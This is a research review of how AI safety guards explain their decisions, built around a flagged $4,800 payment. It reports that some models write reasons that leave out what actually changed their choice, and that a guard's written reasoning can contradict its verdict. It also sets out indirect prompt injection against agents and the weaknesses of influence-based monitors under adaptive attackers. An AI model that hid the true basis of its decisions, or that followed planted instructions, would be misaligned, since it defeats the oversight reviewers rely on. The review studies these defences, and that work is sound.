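Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto compared eight Shapley formulations on the same five datasets and two common kinds of model for tabular data (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*). The datasets cover financial or health risks and include real card payments.

The benchmark includes two measures of faithfulness. The deletion test removes features in order of importance and tracks how fast the model loses confidence. A low score means confidence drops quickly, as it should if the explanation found the features that mattered. The insertion test puts features back in the same order and tracks how fast confidence returns, so a high score is better. The table below also gives each formulation's average rank among the eight for concentration and stability, where a lower number is better.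 Concentration is how much of the credit goes to a few features. Stability is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly, relative to the change in the model's output.

| Formulation | What replaces an absent feature | Concentration (rank) | Stability (rank) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, zero | Zero | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
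| Fixed, mean | The average value | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | Any value in a set range, all equally likely | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Marginal | Values from a random past case | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Joint-marginal | Each value from a separate random past case | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | Values from past cases that resemble the features present | 5.7 | 4.7 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
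| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a different outcome | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from past cases with scores in a chosen range | 2.2 | 6.8 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

No formulation is best on every measure. Filtered conditional values may suit a blocked payment, because the software can draw the reference cases from payments that the guard allowed. The bars then show what sets this payment apart from those that went through. These values were the most concentrated and did best on insertion, but they were the least stable. Marginal values were steadier and spread the credit more widely.

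The difference between deletion scores of 0.11 and 0.16 may not be real, because every formulation's scores varied by 0.07 or more across datasets and models. A deletion test also has to replace the removed feature with something, and it can favour a formulation that happens to use the same replacement. These measures are still useful for finding faults in an explainer, but choosing a display for reviewers based on them would be a mistake, since none of the eight formulations made the analysts in the same study more accurate.

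### Disagreement between explainers

Two tools may explain the same model differently. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) compares two SHAP tools on one recurrent network, using a public set of 590,540 card transactions. DeepExplainer uses the network's internal structure, while KernelExplainer only runs the network on altered inputs. On 200 transactions, the correlation between the two tools' feature rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order. A reviewer could see a different feature at the top of the list because a developer had switched tools.

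They also repeated the explanations on 30 resampled sets of transactions and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.50 for the recurrent network with DeepExplainer and 0.99 for XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, with a SHAP tool designed for trees. Stability therefore depends on the combination of model and tool, and a company would have to measure it for its own guard. High agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because a tool that always put the same irrelevant feature first would score perfectly.

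How a designer divides the input into features can also reorder the bars. Suppose the screen splits "new recipient" into "new name" and "new account number", and the guard treats either one as a sign of a new recipient. The four scores stay the same, but each half now gets a value of 0.168, so the recipient's total falls from 0.455 to 0.337 while the amount's rises from 0.405 to 0.523. The amount becomes the main reason for the flag only because the designer split the recipient into two features. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows a related problem with nearly identical features, whose conditional Shapley values need not get closer as the features become harder to tell apart.

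Agreement among several explainers may not confirm that an attribution is right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tested this on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The researchers extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using those features, then explained the probe with SHAP and two other methods. Finally, they altered the features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted the language model's output between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

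Among 116 features, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP's ranking correlated with the measured size of the effects at only 0.28 and did not predict their direction. The researchers also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited in known ways. It scored 0.79 at identifying the affected features when they added a clause with a clear sentiment, where chance is 0.5, but only 0.52 when they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment.

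This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the attributions explained the probe while the interventions measured the language model. Some of the gap between their results may come from differences between the probe and the model. If a company used such a probe as its guard, an attribution could still faithfully explain why the guard fired. The result is more serious for anyone who uses the same bars to explain what the agent's own model was doing. It also covers only one small model and one task.

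### Proofs that an attribution can mislead

Better software can reduce sampling noise, but some problems remain even when the values are exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, including SHAP, that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. It considers questions about small changes, such as whether a slightly lower amount would lower the score.

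If the amount is the only feature, its Shapley value is the score at $4,800 minus the average score over the reference cases, say 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81. Two guards with the same score at $4,800 and the same average both get 0.81, even if one's score is rising at $4,800 and the other's is falling. The value also depends heavily on payments far from the one under review, so two guards that behave identically between $4,000 and $5,600 can get different values because they treat $50 payments differently.

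Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this holds for any model class about as flexible as an ordinary neural network. For any behaviour near the actual input and any attribution, the class contains a model that has both. No rule for inferring the local behaviour from the attribution is therefore guaranteed to beat a random guess. In the worst case, a rule's specificity (the chance of ruling out a behaviour that is absent) is at most 1 − its sensitivity (the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present), which a coin flip already achieves.

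Because the proof allows for contrived models that training might never produce, the paper also tests ten neural networks trained on each of eight real datasets, five of tables and three of images. The task was to predict from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to the feature mattered at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

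The theorem covers less than its title suggests, because it concerns features that can take many values and questions about nearby values. "New recipient" is either true or false, and the four scores in the example are enough to answer every question about that guard. The words of an email are closer to the theorem's setting, since each could be replaced in many ways, but the experiments did not include text. The theorem does rule out reading a long bar as "lower this and the score will drop" or a missing bar as "this makes no difference", which are mistakes reviewers could easily make.

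Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raised a different objection, which does apply to true-or-false features. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They found classifiers for which some irrelevant features have nonzero Shapley values and some relevant features have a Shapley value of zero.

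One of their small classifiers can serve as a payment rule. The guard blocks a payment to a new recipient if the amount is unusual. It blocks a payment to a known recipient if the email says "urgent", whatever the amount. The reference is all eight combinations of the three features, equally weighted, as in their paper.

| Blocked payment | Recipient | Amount | Wording of the email |
|---|---|---|---|
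| New recipient, unusual amount, "urgent" | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| New recipient, unusual amount, no "urgent" | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

In the second payment, the guard does not use the wording because the recipient is new, but the missing "urgent" still gets a bar that seems to count in the payment's favour. In the first payment, the new recipient gets an attribution of zero, although "new recipient and unusual amount" is one of the two sufficient sets. A new recipient turns the block on in some combinations and off in others, and the effects cancel.

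*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in true-or-false functions with any number of variables, not just three. How often this happens with trained guards is unknown, and the paper leaves the question to later work. Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP tool's output with exact Shapley values, using models simple enough to compute them, and found that the two rankings almost never matched.

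### Replies and repairs

Defenders of Shapley values can answer that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The −0.125 is a true average over all eight combinations, half of which involve known recipients, for whom the wording does matter. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that any reading of a zero for an essential feature would mislead a person who has to decide. That reply is persuasive for a blocked payment, because the reviewer wants to know about this payment and the average includes payments to other kinds of recipient.

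One remedy is to use a single stated reference case. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many versions of Shapley values make the uniqueness proof meaningless in practice, and they prove a new uniqueness result for values with a single stated reference. For the payment rule, suppose the reference is a usual amount, a known recipient and no "urgent". The second payment's values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is a sensible account of the block because the email matches the reference. But in the first payment, the recipient still gets zero.

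Chen and Guo show that a word's fixed-reference value can't be negative if the word raises the score, or leaves it unchanged, in every context compared with its neutral replacement. This rules out one kind of reversed bar. The guarantee doesn't apply when a word's effect depends on context, as the new recipient's does in the payment rule.

Other researchers have tried to build scores that always give irrelevant features zero. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) starts from sufficient sets and from sets of features that could change the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva proposed a score that lists every smallest sufficient set. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Any score that always gives irrelevant features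 zero is therefore also hard to compute. The computation might still be manageable for a guard with a handful of named fields, and the result would suit a reviewer well. The reviewer could see, for example, that a new recipient and an unusual amount are together enough for a block but neither is enough alone, which the two bars did not show.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend rerunning the model on altered inputs instead. They calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, even assuming a limit on how sharply the output can change. But a reviewer usually has a narrower question, such as whether the guard would still block the payment if the recipient were on file, which takes one run to answer.

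Attributions have a better record when developers use them to look for faults. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied SHAP to language models that detect phishing emails and found that the best model relied on a simple, brittle rule. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) concerns defences that run a model on many randomly shortened copies of an input. When one such defence flagged a prompt as harmful, a Shapley-style method could locate the harmful request inside the surrounding text. In both settings, someone can check a suspicion against many other examples before acting on it, whereas a reviewer with one blocked payment has only the attributions for that payment.

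## Can a guard show the words or reasons behind its own decision?

Attention displays and SHAP reconstruct a guard's reasons from its internal calculations or its scores. A developer can also train the guard to explain its own decision, either by marking the words that make an input unsafe or by writing out its reasoning. For the blocked transfer, one guard might mark the account number and the phrase "our new bank details". Another might write that the email asks for payment to an account the company has never used. A reviewer can read either explanation faster than a row of Shapley values, but a guard can learn to produce sensible explanations without using them to reach its verdict.

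### A guard that labels words

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* presents LEG, a guard that checks prompts to a language model, not tool calls. A transformer encoder computes a vector for each token of the prompt. One small layer combines the vectors to classify the whole prompt as safe or unsafe, and another classifies each token from its own vector. Training adjusts the encoder for both tasks at once. The largest version has 304 million parameters and takes about 15 milliseconds to classify a prompt and label its words, whereas SHAP has to rerun a guard many times.

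Training LEG to label words was harder because existing datasets only record whether a whole prompt is safe. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to create the word labels. They asked it twice about each prompt, once why the prompt was considered safe and once why it was considered unsafe, and requested the words responsible each time. Language models tend to accept the premise of a question, so one of the two questions always pushed towards the wrong answer. The researchers used the labels only if the model reached the correct verdict both times, and they kept only the words that appeared in both lists. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, "hack" and "steal personal data" were in both lists, while "account" was in only one. This gave word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts in each of three datasets. LEG learned only the verdict from the rest.

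The table compares LEG with three alternatives, using the large version of each and testing on the dataset their training data came from. It reports F1 for the words marked unsafe, from 0 to 100, which is high only if a method marks most of the labelled words and few others. LIME, an older method related to SHAP, removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's score. The word-only model was trained on the same word labels as LEG but not to classify prompts.

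| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Word-only model | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |

The score on which LEG beats SHAP measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels, so LEG's lead isn't evidence that a guard explains itself better than an outside method can. The word-only model also scores far above SHAP, even though it makes no safety decision and so has none to explain. Both LEG and the word-only model were trained to imitate the labels. SHAP and LIME used the labels only to choose a cut-off, and they explained a separate classifier. If that classifier relied on odd words, a faithful explanation would have marked them and scored lower.

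The comparison is therefore mostly about plausibility, and the evidence for that is modest. One person marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset. Those labels agreed with GPT-4o-mini's at a Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many disagreements were only about where a phrase ended, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". Against the person's labels, the large LEG's F1 was between 50 and 66.

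LEG's design does not guarantee faithfulness either. The verdict and the word labels come from a shared encoder, but the labels do not feed into the verdict, so the marked words may not be the ones that determined the verdict.

### Hiding the marked words

The researchers tested faithfulness by hiding the words that LEG had marked most confidently and running it again. On AEGIS2.0, the F1 of the large version's verdicts fell from 87.8 with the full prompt to 66.1 with one word hidden, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. If few of its remaining flags were false alarms, LEG still caught roughly a quarter of the unsafe prompts with three words hidden. On WildGuardMix, hiding three words lowered F1 only from 88.0 to 77.7, so most of the correct flags there did not depend on those words alone.

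The test proves that the verdict uses information in the marked words, since hiding them would otherwise have changed nothing. To prove that LEG marked the words it relied on most, the researchers would also have needed a control, such as hiding the same number of random words or the words SHAP picked.

Hiding words can also change the correct answer. Without "hack" and "steal personal data", the request above is not clearly harmful, and a good guard might well let it through, but the test counts that as an error because it keeps the original label. Any competent guard would do badly on prompts without their dangerous words. A careful person who had never seen LEG could probably write a word list that passes the test, so a plausible explanation can pass without being especially faithful.

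A later guard called ARBITER quotes whole phrases from the prompt. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) deleted these phrases from prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged. ARBITER's average probability for "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to 0.19 on AEGIS2.0, but only to 0.56 on WildGuardMix. This test also lacked a comparison with random deletions.

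### Guards that write out their reasoning

ShieldLM, a guard from 2024, explains its verdicts in sentences and follows human-written rules. GuardReasoner, from 2025, writes several steps of reasoning before its verdict, as do many later guards. A language model uses what it has already written as input, so reasoning that comes first can influence the verdict.

Reasoning written after a guard has made its decision can't show what led to that decision. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard for agents' tool calls that returns its reasoning and, in doubtful cases, a question for a person. Its output format puts the decision before the reasoning. In *CORA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phone apps, a separate model writes the rationale after the system has rejected an action. Such explanations may still be useful assessments of the action, but a reviewer would be wrong to treat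 them as records of how the guard decided.

Even when a guard writes its reasoning before its verdict, it has often learned from reasoning written to justify a known verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model each training example with its correct verdict and had it write the reasoning. They discarded reasoning that misapplied the safety policy or did not support the verdict, then trained their guard on the rest. A guard trained this way can learn to write a case for "unsafe" without learning to use that reasoning to reach its verdict.

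A guard's written reasoning sometimes contradicts its verdict. Wang and colleagues found that some guards identified a harm in their reasoning but gave a "safe" verdict, while others blocked a prompt after describing it as harmless. A reviewer will see only the second kind of contradiction, because an action with a "safe" verdict goes ahead without a flag.

ARBITER writes the strongest argument that a prompt is safe, the strongest argument that it is unsafe, and a short deliberation, then names the winning argument and gives its verdict. Two people read its reasoning on 200 prompts and found that the deliberation agreed with the verdict in about 85% of them. Some of the other deliberations may have reached no clear conclusion, because those in the training data were limited to 40 tokens. The one-word winner matched the verdict 99.5% of the time.

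When ARBITER blocked a prompt but its reasoning favoured approval, the verdict was probably the better guide for a reviewer. The reasoning matched the correct label in about 80% of the 200 cases, while the verdicts were right about 86% of the time on the full test set. But half of the 200 prompts were unsafe. Where most flags are false alarms, as in the company's traffic, the reasoning could be right more often.

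Training can reduce these contradictions. An AI evaluator scored how well the reasoning applied the policy and supported the verdict, and the average rose from 8.0 to 9.4 out of 10 for the larger ConsisGuard model. Even reasoning that supports the verdict may not show how the model reached it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write plausible reasons while deciding through partly separate internal processes, and they added a training step meant to tie the written reasons to the decision.

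### Does the reasoning determine the verdict?

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples with and without written reasoning. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. When a reasoning guard wrote new reasoning several times for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of them. Na also used a probe to estimate, from the guard's internal state, whether the input was harmful. The estimate was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the guard has largely decided before it writes, and that the text justifies that decision.

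The repeated sampling is weak evidence for this, because sound reasoning from the same facts should also reach the same verdict each time. The probe is more persuasive, since reasoning that decided the verdict would normally change the estimate. The accuracy comparison also has some independent support. When Islam and colleagues added simple reasoning to a guard and kept the usual training method, F1 for its verdicts fell in all nine combinations of training and test data. Their full method did better than the guard without reasoning in eight of the nine, but it also changed how training weighted the parts of the output, so the gain may not come from the reasoning.

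These experiments used short texts with a simple verdict. Na expects reasoning to matter more when a policy has several steps or the guard has to look something up, which is true of many payments. Na also acknowledges that a readable rationale can be useful for audits even if it never changes a verdict.

A company could check whether the reasoning mattered for a particular flag by running the guard again without it. If the transfer scores 0.91 with or without the reasoning, the guard did not need the reasoning to block it. *AdaGuard* (2026) builds a similar comparison into training. The guard gets its largest reward when reasoning corrects a verdict that would otherwise be wrong, and its largest penalty when reasoning makes a correct verdict wrong.

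Some newer guards no longer write out their reasoning, largely to save time. ARBITER takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a comparable guard without reasoning. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses written rationales early in training, then compresses the steps into the model's internal states. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that can turn internal reasoning back into text. One annotator checked 100 reconstructions against the teacher model's reasoning and the guard's verdicts, and they generally matched. The reconstructions therefore resemble the reasoning the guard learned from, but they may not match what happened inside the guard.

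### The action or its presentation

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing an irrelevant detail and checking that the decision and the explanation both stay the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes this test for language models that judge other models' work.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran such a test on six models. Each model chose the better of two answers and gave a short reason. The researchers labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. Qwen3 mentioned them in 57% of its reasons, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. The models were acting as judges rather than guards, and most are now old, but the result shows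 that a reason can sound complete while omitting something that changed the decision.

Guards can also react to the surface wording of an input. One test of LEG used harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The large version wrongly flagged 1.6% of them after training on WildGuardMix, but 22% after training on AEGIS2.0. A reviewer who saw "kill" marked would not know which of these two guards had marked it.

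The most direct evidence for agents comes from Demirkiran and Ernstberger's *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (October 2026). They took 64 proposed agent actions from a benchmark, half of them labelled unsafe, and reworded them in ways meant not to change whether each action was safe. They then compared how often guards blocked the original and reworded versions. To separate the effect of the wording from random variation, they ran each version three times on two of the guards and included a control that changed only the formatting.

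When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was the guard, one change lowered the share of blocked actions by 8.3 percentage points and another raised it by 11.5. The formatting control lowered it by 1.6. The guard blocked every unsafe action in every version, so only the share of safe actions blocked changed. The table below shows the shares implied by the study's accuracy figures. The last column divides the share of unsafe actions blocked by the share of safe actions blocked. A block should multiply the odds of harm by this ratio.

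| Wording | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | Effect of a block on the odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 53% | × 1.9 |
| First change | 100% | 36% | × 2.7 |
| Second change | 100% | 76% | × 1.3 |

A block from the same guard was thus worth about twice as much under one wording as under another. The same changes had little effect on two other guards. They shifted the blocking rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.0 and 1.0 points. A compressed copy of TS-Guard, a guard built for tool calls, changed 3 of 64 decisions after the first change and 3 of 63 after the second. The sample was small and not random, so the exact sizes of these effects may not hold elsewhere, but a company can't assume that its own guard behaves like either Haiku or Luna.

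Past decisions alone would not have shown whether a feature affected Luna's decisions. In existing records, Luna's block rate for safe actions was 10.5 points higher when they had the feature that the first change altered. But altering that feature made no difference on average, so the gap in the records probably came from other differences between the actions with and without it.

For the $4,800 transfer, the reviewer needs to know whether the guard reacted to the payee, amount and account number or to the way the software presented them. Neither marked words nor a written reason reliably shows this. The software could instead present the same transfer in several ways, run the guard a few times on each, and show how often it blocked. A block that appears under only one wording is weak evidence of harm. If the guard blocks every version, its decision at least does not depend on those differences.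 Someone has to decide carefully beforehand which changes are harmless, because pressure to pay quickly may be style in one email and a sign of fraud in another. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had no independent person confirm that their changes left the actions equally safe, so some of Haiku's shifts may have been reasonable responses to a real difference.

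## Does knowing what influenced an action show whether it was authorised?

Some guards estimate how much each part of the context contributed to an agent's proposed action, and raise a flag if outside text contributed more than the user's request. Such a guard might flag the $4,800 transfer because the email contributed more than the request did. This could mean that an attacker has taken control of the agent, or that the agent needed an account number and found one in the email.

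### How guards measure influence

These guards defend against planted instructions in the material an agent reads, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, describe a guard that removes each source in turn and measures how much less likely the proposed action becomes:

influence of a source = [log P(action with everything present) − log P(action without the source)] ÷ number of tokens in the action

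Here P is the probability that a language model assigns to the exact text of the tool call. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, so a smaller model estimates them. The guard runs this check only for privileged actions, such as sending or deleting something. By default, it reacts when any outside text has more influence than the user's request.

Suppose the tool call for the transfer has 25 tokens, including an account number of ten random digits. If the only text that contains the number is removed, the model has to guess it, with one chance in ten billion of being right. Removing that text therefore lowers the log probability of the call by about 23, whoever wrote the text. Suppose also that removing the rest of the email lowers it by 1, and removing the instruction to pay the supplier lowers it by 12.

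| Who supplied the account number | Influence of the request | Influence of the email | Request minus email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, in the request | 1.40 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| The supplier, in a genuine email | 0.48 | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| A thief, in an email with the same wording | 0.48 | 0.96 | −0.48 |

The guard would react the same way to the supplier's email and the thief's email. Many attacks are easier to recognise than this one because the planted text makes the agent do something the user never mentioned. Removing the user's request then hardly changes the probability of the action, so the gap is much wider.

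*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests influence by running the agent again. A language model first rewrites the outside text to weaken any wording that steers the agent, while trying to keep the facts. The agent then chooses its next action using the rewritten text. If it proposes the same tool call with the same arguments, the original call passes automatically. If it no longer uses that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it uses the tool with different arguments, a judge model decides whether the original call fits the user's task.

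*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a third guard, uses attention weights only to select text for a monitor model to check. It averages the weights over all heads, finds where they are highest, and passes the surrounding text to the monitor. These high points are often attention sinks, which the guard uses as markers for nearby text. The monitor then applies written rules, one of which is that instructions the task requires do not count as injections.

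### Evidence that influence helps to detect attacks

All three guards stopped most attacks in their developers' tests. Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on 115 retail tasks against an attacker that could read the conversation and adapt to it. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced the share of successful attacks from 89% to 4%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of tasks with the guard and 74% without it. A text classifier reduced successful attacks to 6%, but also reduced completed tasks to 55%.

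He et al. report that none of 882 attack cases succeeded against AttriGuard under any of four standard kinds of attack. They also let an attacker adapt to each defence on a sample of 61 cases. In that test, 7% of attacks succeeded against AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, compared with 30% to 82% against three other defences.

The AgentWatcher guard cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, from 22% to 1% or less. Measuring influence may have contributed little to that result. When Wang and colleagues skipped the attention step, which selects influential passages, and gave the monitor the whole context, the results were about the same. Selecting passages helped more on some long documents. Each check takes 8 to 10 seconds, so the researchers advise using the guard only for risky actions.

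These guards can mostly work without a person, but their developers suggest involving one in some cases. Kim and colleagues advise against relying on CausalArmor alone and recommend that users confirm high-risk actions, while He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. The user then has to know what a finding about influence implies.

### The same action with a different source

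An ordinary test of a guard compares attacks with harmless tasks, so the outside text, the proposed action and its authorisation may all change together. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) separates these factors. In its main example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and the agent has to look up her account number with a banking tool. The number must influence the transfer, but the tool has no authority to choose who gets the money.

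The researchers first looked at benchmark tasks without attacks. The user's side had more influence in 75% of decisions where the user had supplied the necessary value, and in 17% where the agent had to look it up. There were only 29 decisions in all, and they differed in other ways, so the researchers built a controlled test.

The test used 24 cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. In each case, the researchers moved one required value from the user's request to the result of a legitimate tool. The user's permission, the value, the exact action and its intended effect stayed the same. The score was the influence of the request minus the influence of outside text, so a lower score made the action look more like an attack.

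The score fell in all 24 cases, whether Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 12B calculated it. With Llama, the request's influence fell by 0.43 on average and the tool's rose by 0.75, which lowered the score by 1.18. With Gemma, the score fell by 1.01. The value that had moved accounted for 99.7% of the change with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma. A measure of influence should respond this way, since the source of the information had changed. But with the threshold at zero, the move alone switched the guard from allowing the action to flagging it in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

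Ahad and colleagues then made the action unauthorised, for example by sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice. Compared with the authorised action that used a tool, the score fell by a further 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. The signal therefore contains information about attacks, but on average a harmless lookup affected the score about twice as much as a change of recipient. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma.

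The researchers built these cases to isolate one change, so the results do not show how often legitimate lookups trigger false alarms in practice. They also supplied the unauthorised actions instead of waiting for an agent to propose them. CausalArmor's code was not available, so they rebuilt its score from the published description. The rebuilt version let through about 3% of attacks, which suggests it was a reasonable copy, but the original might differ in detail.

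A false alarm in CausalArmor also does less harm than it might seem, because the guard cleans the suspicious text, hides the agent's earlier reasoning and asks the agent to choose again, rather than refusing the action. In a separate check of 26 harmless decisions, the rebuilt guard did this 18 times, adding about 2.4 seconds each time. That may well be tolerable in an automatic system, but the same signal becomes more harmful if a review screen presents it as a reason to think that a payment is fraudulent.

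### From influence to a decision

The audit also traced influence through to the decisions of three guards. The last column below is again the ratio of the two shares, which here shows how much a flag or block changes the odds that an action is unauthorised.

| Guard | Unauthorised actions stopped | Authorised actions stopped | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama score, threshold at zero | 75% | 63% | × 1.2 |
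| Gemma score, threshold at zero | 92% | 73% | × 1.3 |
| AgentWatcher, outside text agrees with the user | 88% | 17% | × 5.3 |
| AgentWatcher, outside text conflicts with the user | 100% | 100% | × 1.0 |
| AttriGuard | 36% | 47% | × 0.8 |

The tests differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the guards. The cases are also harder than normal traffic, because each unauthorised action is paired with a closely matching authorised one.

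A stricter threshold makes a flag more informative but misses more attacks. At settings that flagged no authorised actions, the Llama score caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions and the Gemma score caught 18. Ahad and colleagues found those settings by searching the same cases, so the settings would probably produce some false alarms on new cases.

AgentWatcher separated authorised from unauthorised actions fairly well when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but it flagged every action when the text conflicted with the request. The monitor's task is to decide whether the text contains an injection, and the text may contain one even if the agent ignores it and does what the user asked. In that case, the flag can be correct about the text but doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to approve the action.

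AttriGuard's result depends on which actions reach its judge. The researchers ran it 240 times on each kind of action.

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically after an exact match | 70 (29%) | 138 (58%) |
| Reached the judge | 169 (70%) | 101 (42%) |
| Blocked by the judge, as a share of those it saw | 112 (66%) | 86 (85%) |
| Blocked overall | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

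The judge was stricter with unauthorised actions, but it reviewed fewer of them. In more than half of the unauthorised runs, the agent proposed exactly the same call again after the rewriting, so the call passed without review. Ahad and colleagues could not establish why. In a case like the $4,800 transfer, a possible reason is that rewriting an email to remove its commands leaves the account number in place, and an agent that still needs a number will use it again.

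The overall difference of 10.8 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval that runs from unauthorised actions being blocked 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often, so AttriGuard may not block authorised actions more often. The data do show that the guard can't be judged by its strict final check alone. A human reviewer who took the judge's place would never see the 138 unauthorised actions that passed automatically.

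### What happened when the agents kept working

AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish their work. They chose 14 benchmark tasks and ran each five times in every condition. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it. This is good evidence that a guard based on influence can prevent harm, although the conflicting text was always the same instruction and did not adapt to the guard.

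When the text conflicted with the user, the authorised outcome occurred in 38 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 47 with it, though that increase could be due to chance. When the text agreed with the user, the number fell from 60 without AttriGuard to 52 with it. The researchers had expected AttriGuard to reduce authorised outcomes more when the text conflicted than when it agreed.

The agent's actions after a block partly explain this. With conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorised outcome, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and in all nine cases the user did not get the authorised outcome. A reviewer could have reversed those nine blocks, but only with evidence that the user had authorised the proposals.

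### What the user's instruction allows

An agent may not distinguish influence from authority on its own. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave agents 450 tasks and changed only whether a statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The agents' actions differed in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% when it supported that evidence. These low figures do not prove that agents obey untrusted sources, since an agent may have ignored the statement in both versions.

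A guard can instead establish what the user permitted before the agent reads any outside text. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that turns the request into a fixed contract listing the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. Tool results "establish facts but grant no authority". For the transfer, the contract might say that the account number must come from the supplier file. The check would then reject a number from an email and accept one from the file, regardless of how much either influenced the agent. Attacks succeeded in 0.56% of tests on one benchmark and in none on the other five. The protection depends on the contract matching what the user meant, which is hard to ensure when a request is as short as "pay the supplier".

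*ARGUS* (2026) still uses influence but also checks whether a complete chain of harmless causes supports each action that changes something. This could distinguish a necessary lookup from a planted command better than a single comparison of influence can.

Even an authorised payment may go to the wrong account. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to read a file and invite the person listed there. If someone has tampered with the file, the agent is still acting within its authority, and the fault lies in the user's trust in the file. If the user had said "pay the account in the email", a transfer to the thief's account would be authorised, and the company would still lose $4,800. In their tests of AttriGuard, He and colleagues left out tasks like this, and they acknowledge that attribution alone cannot verify whether such content is genuine.

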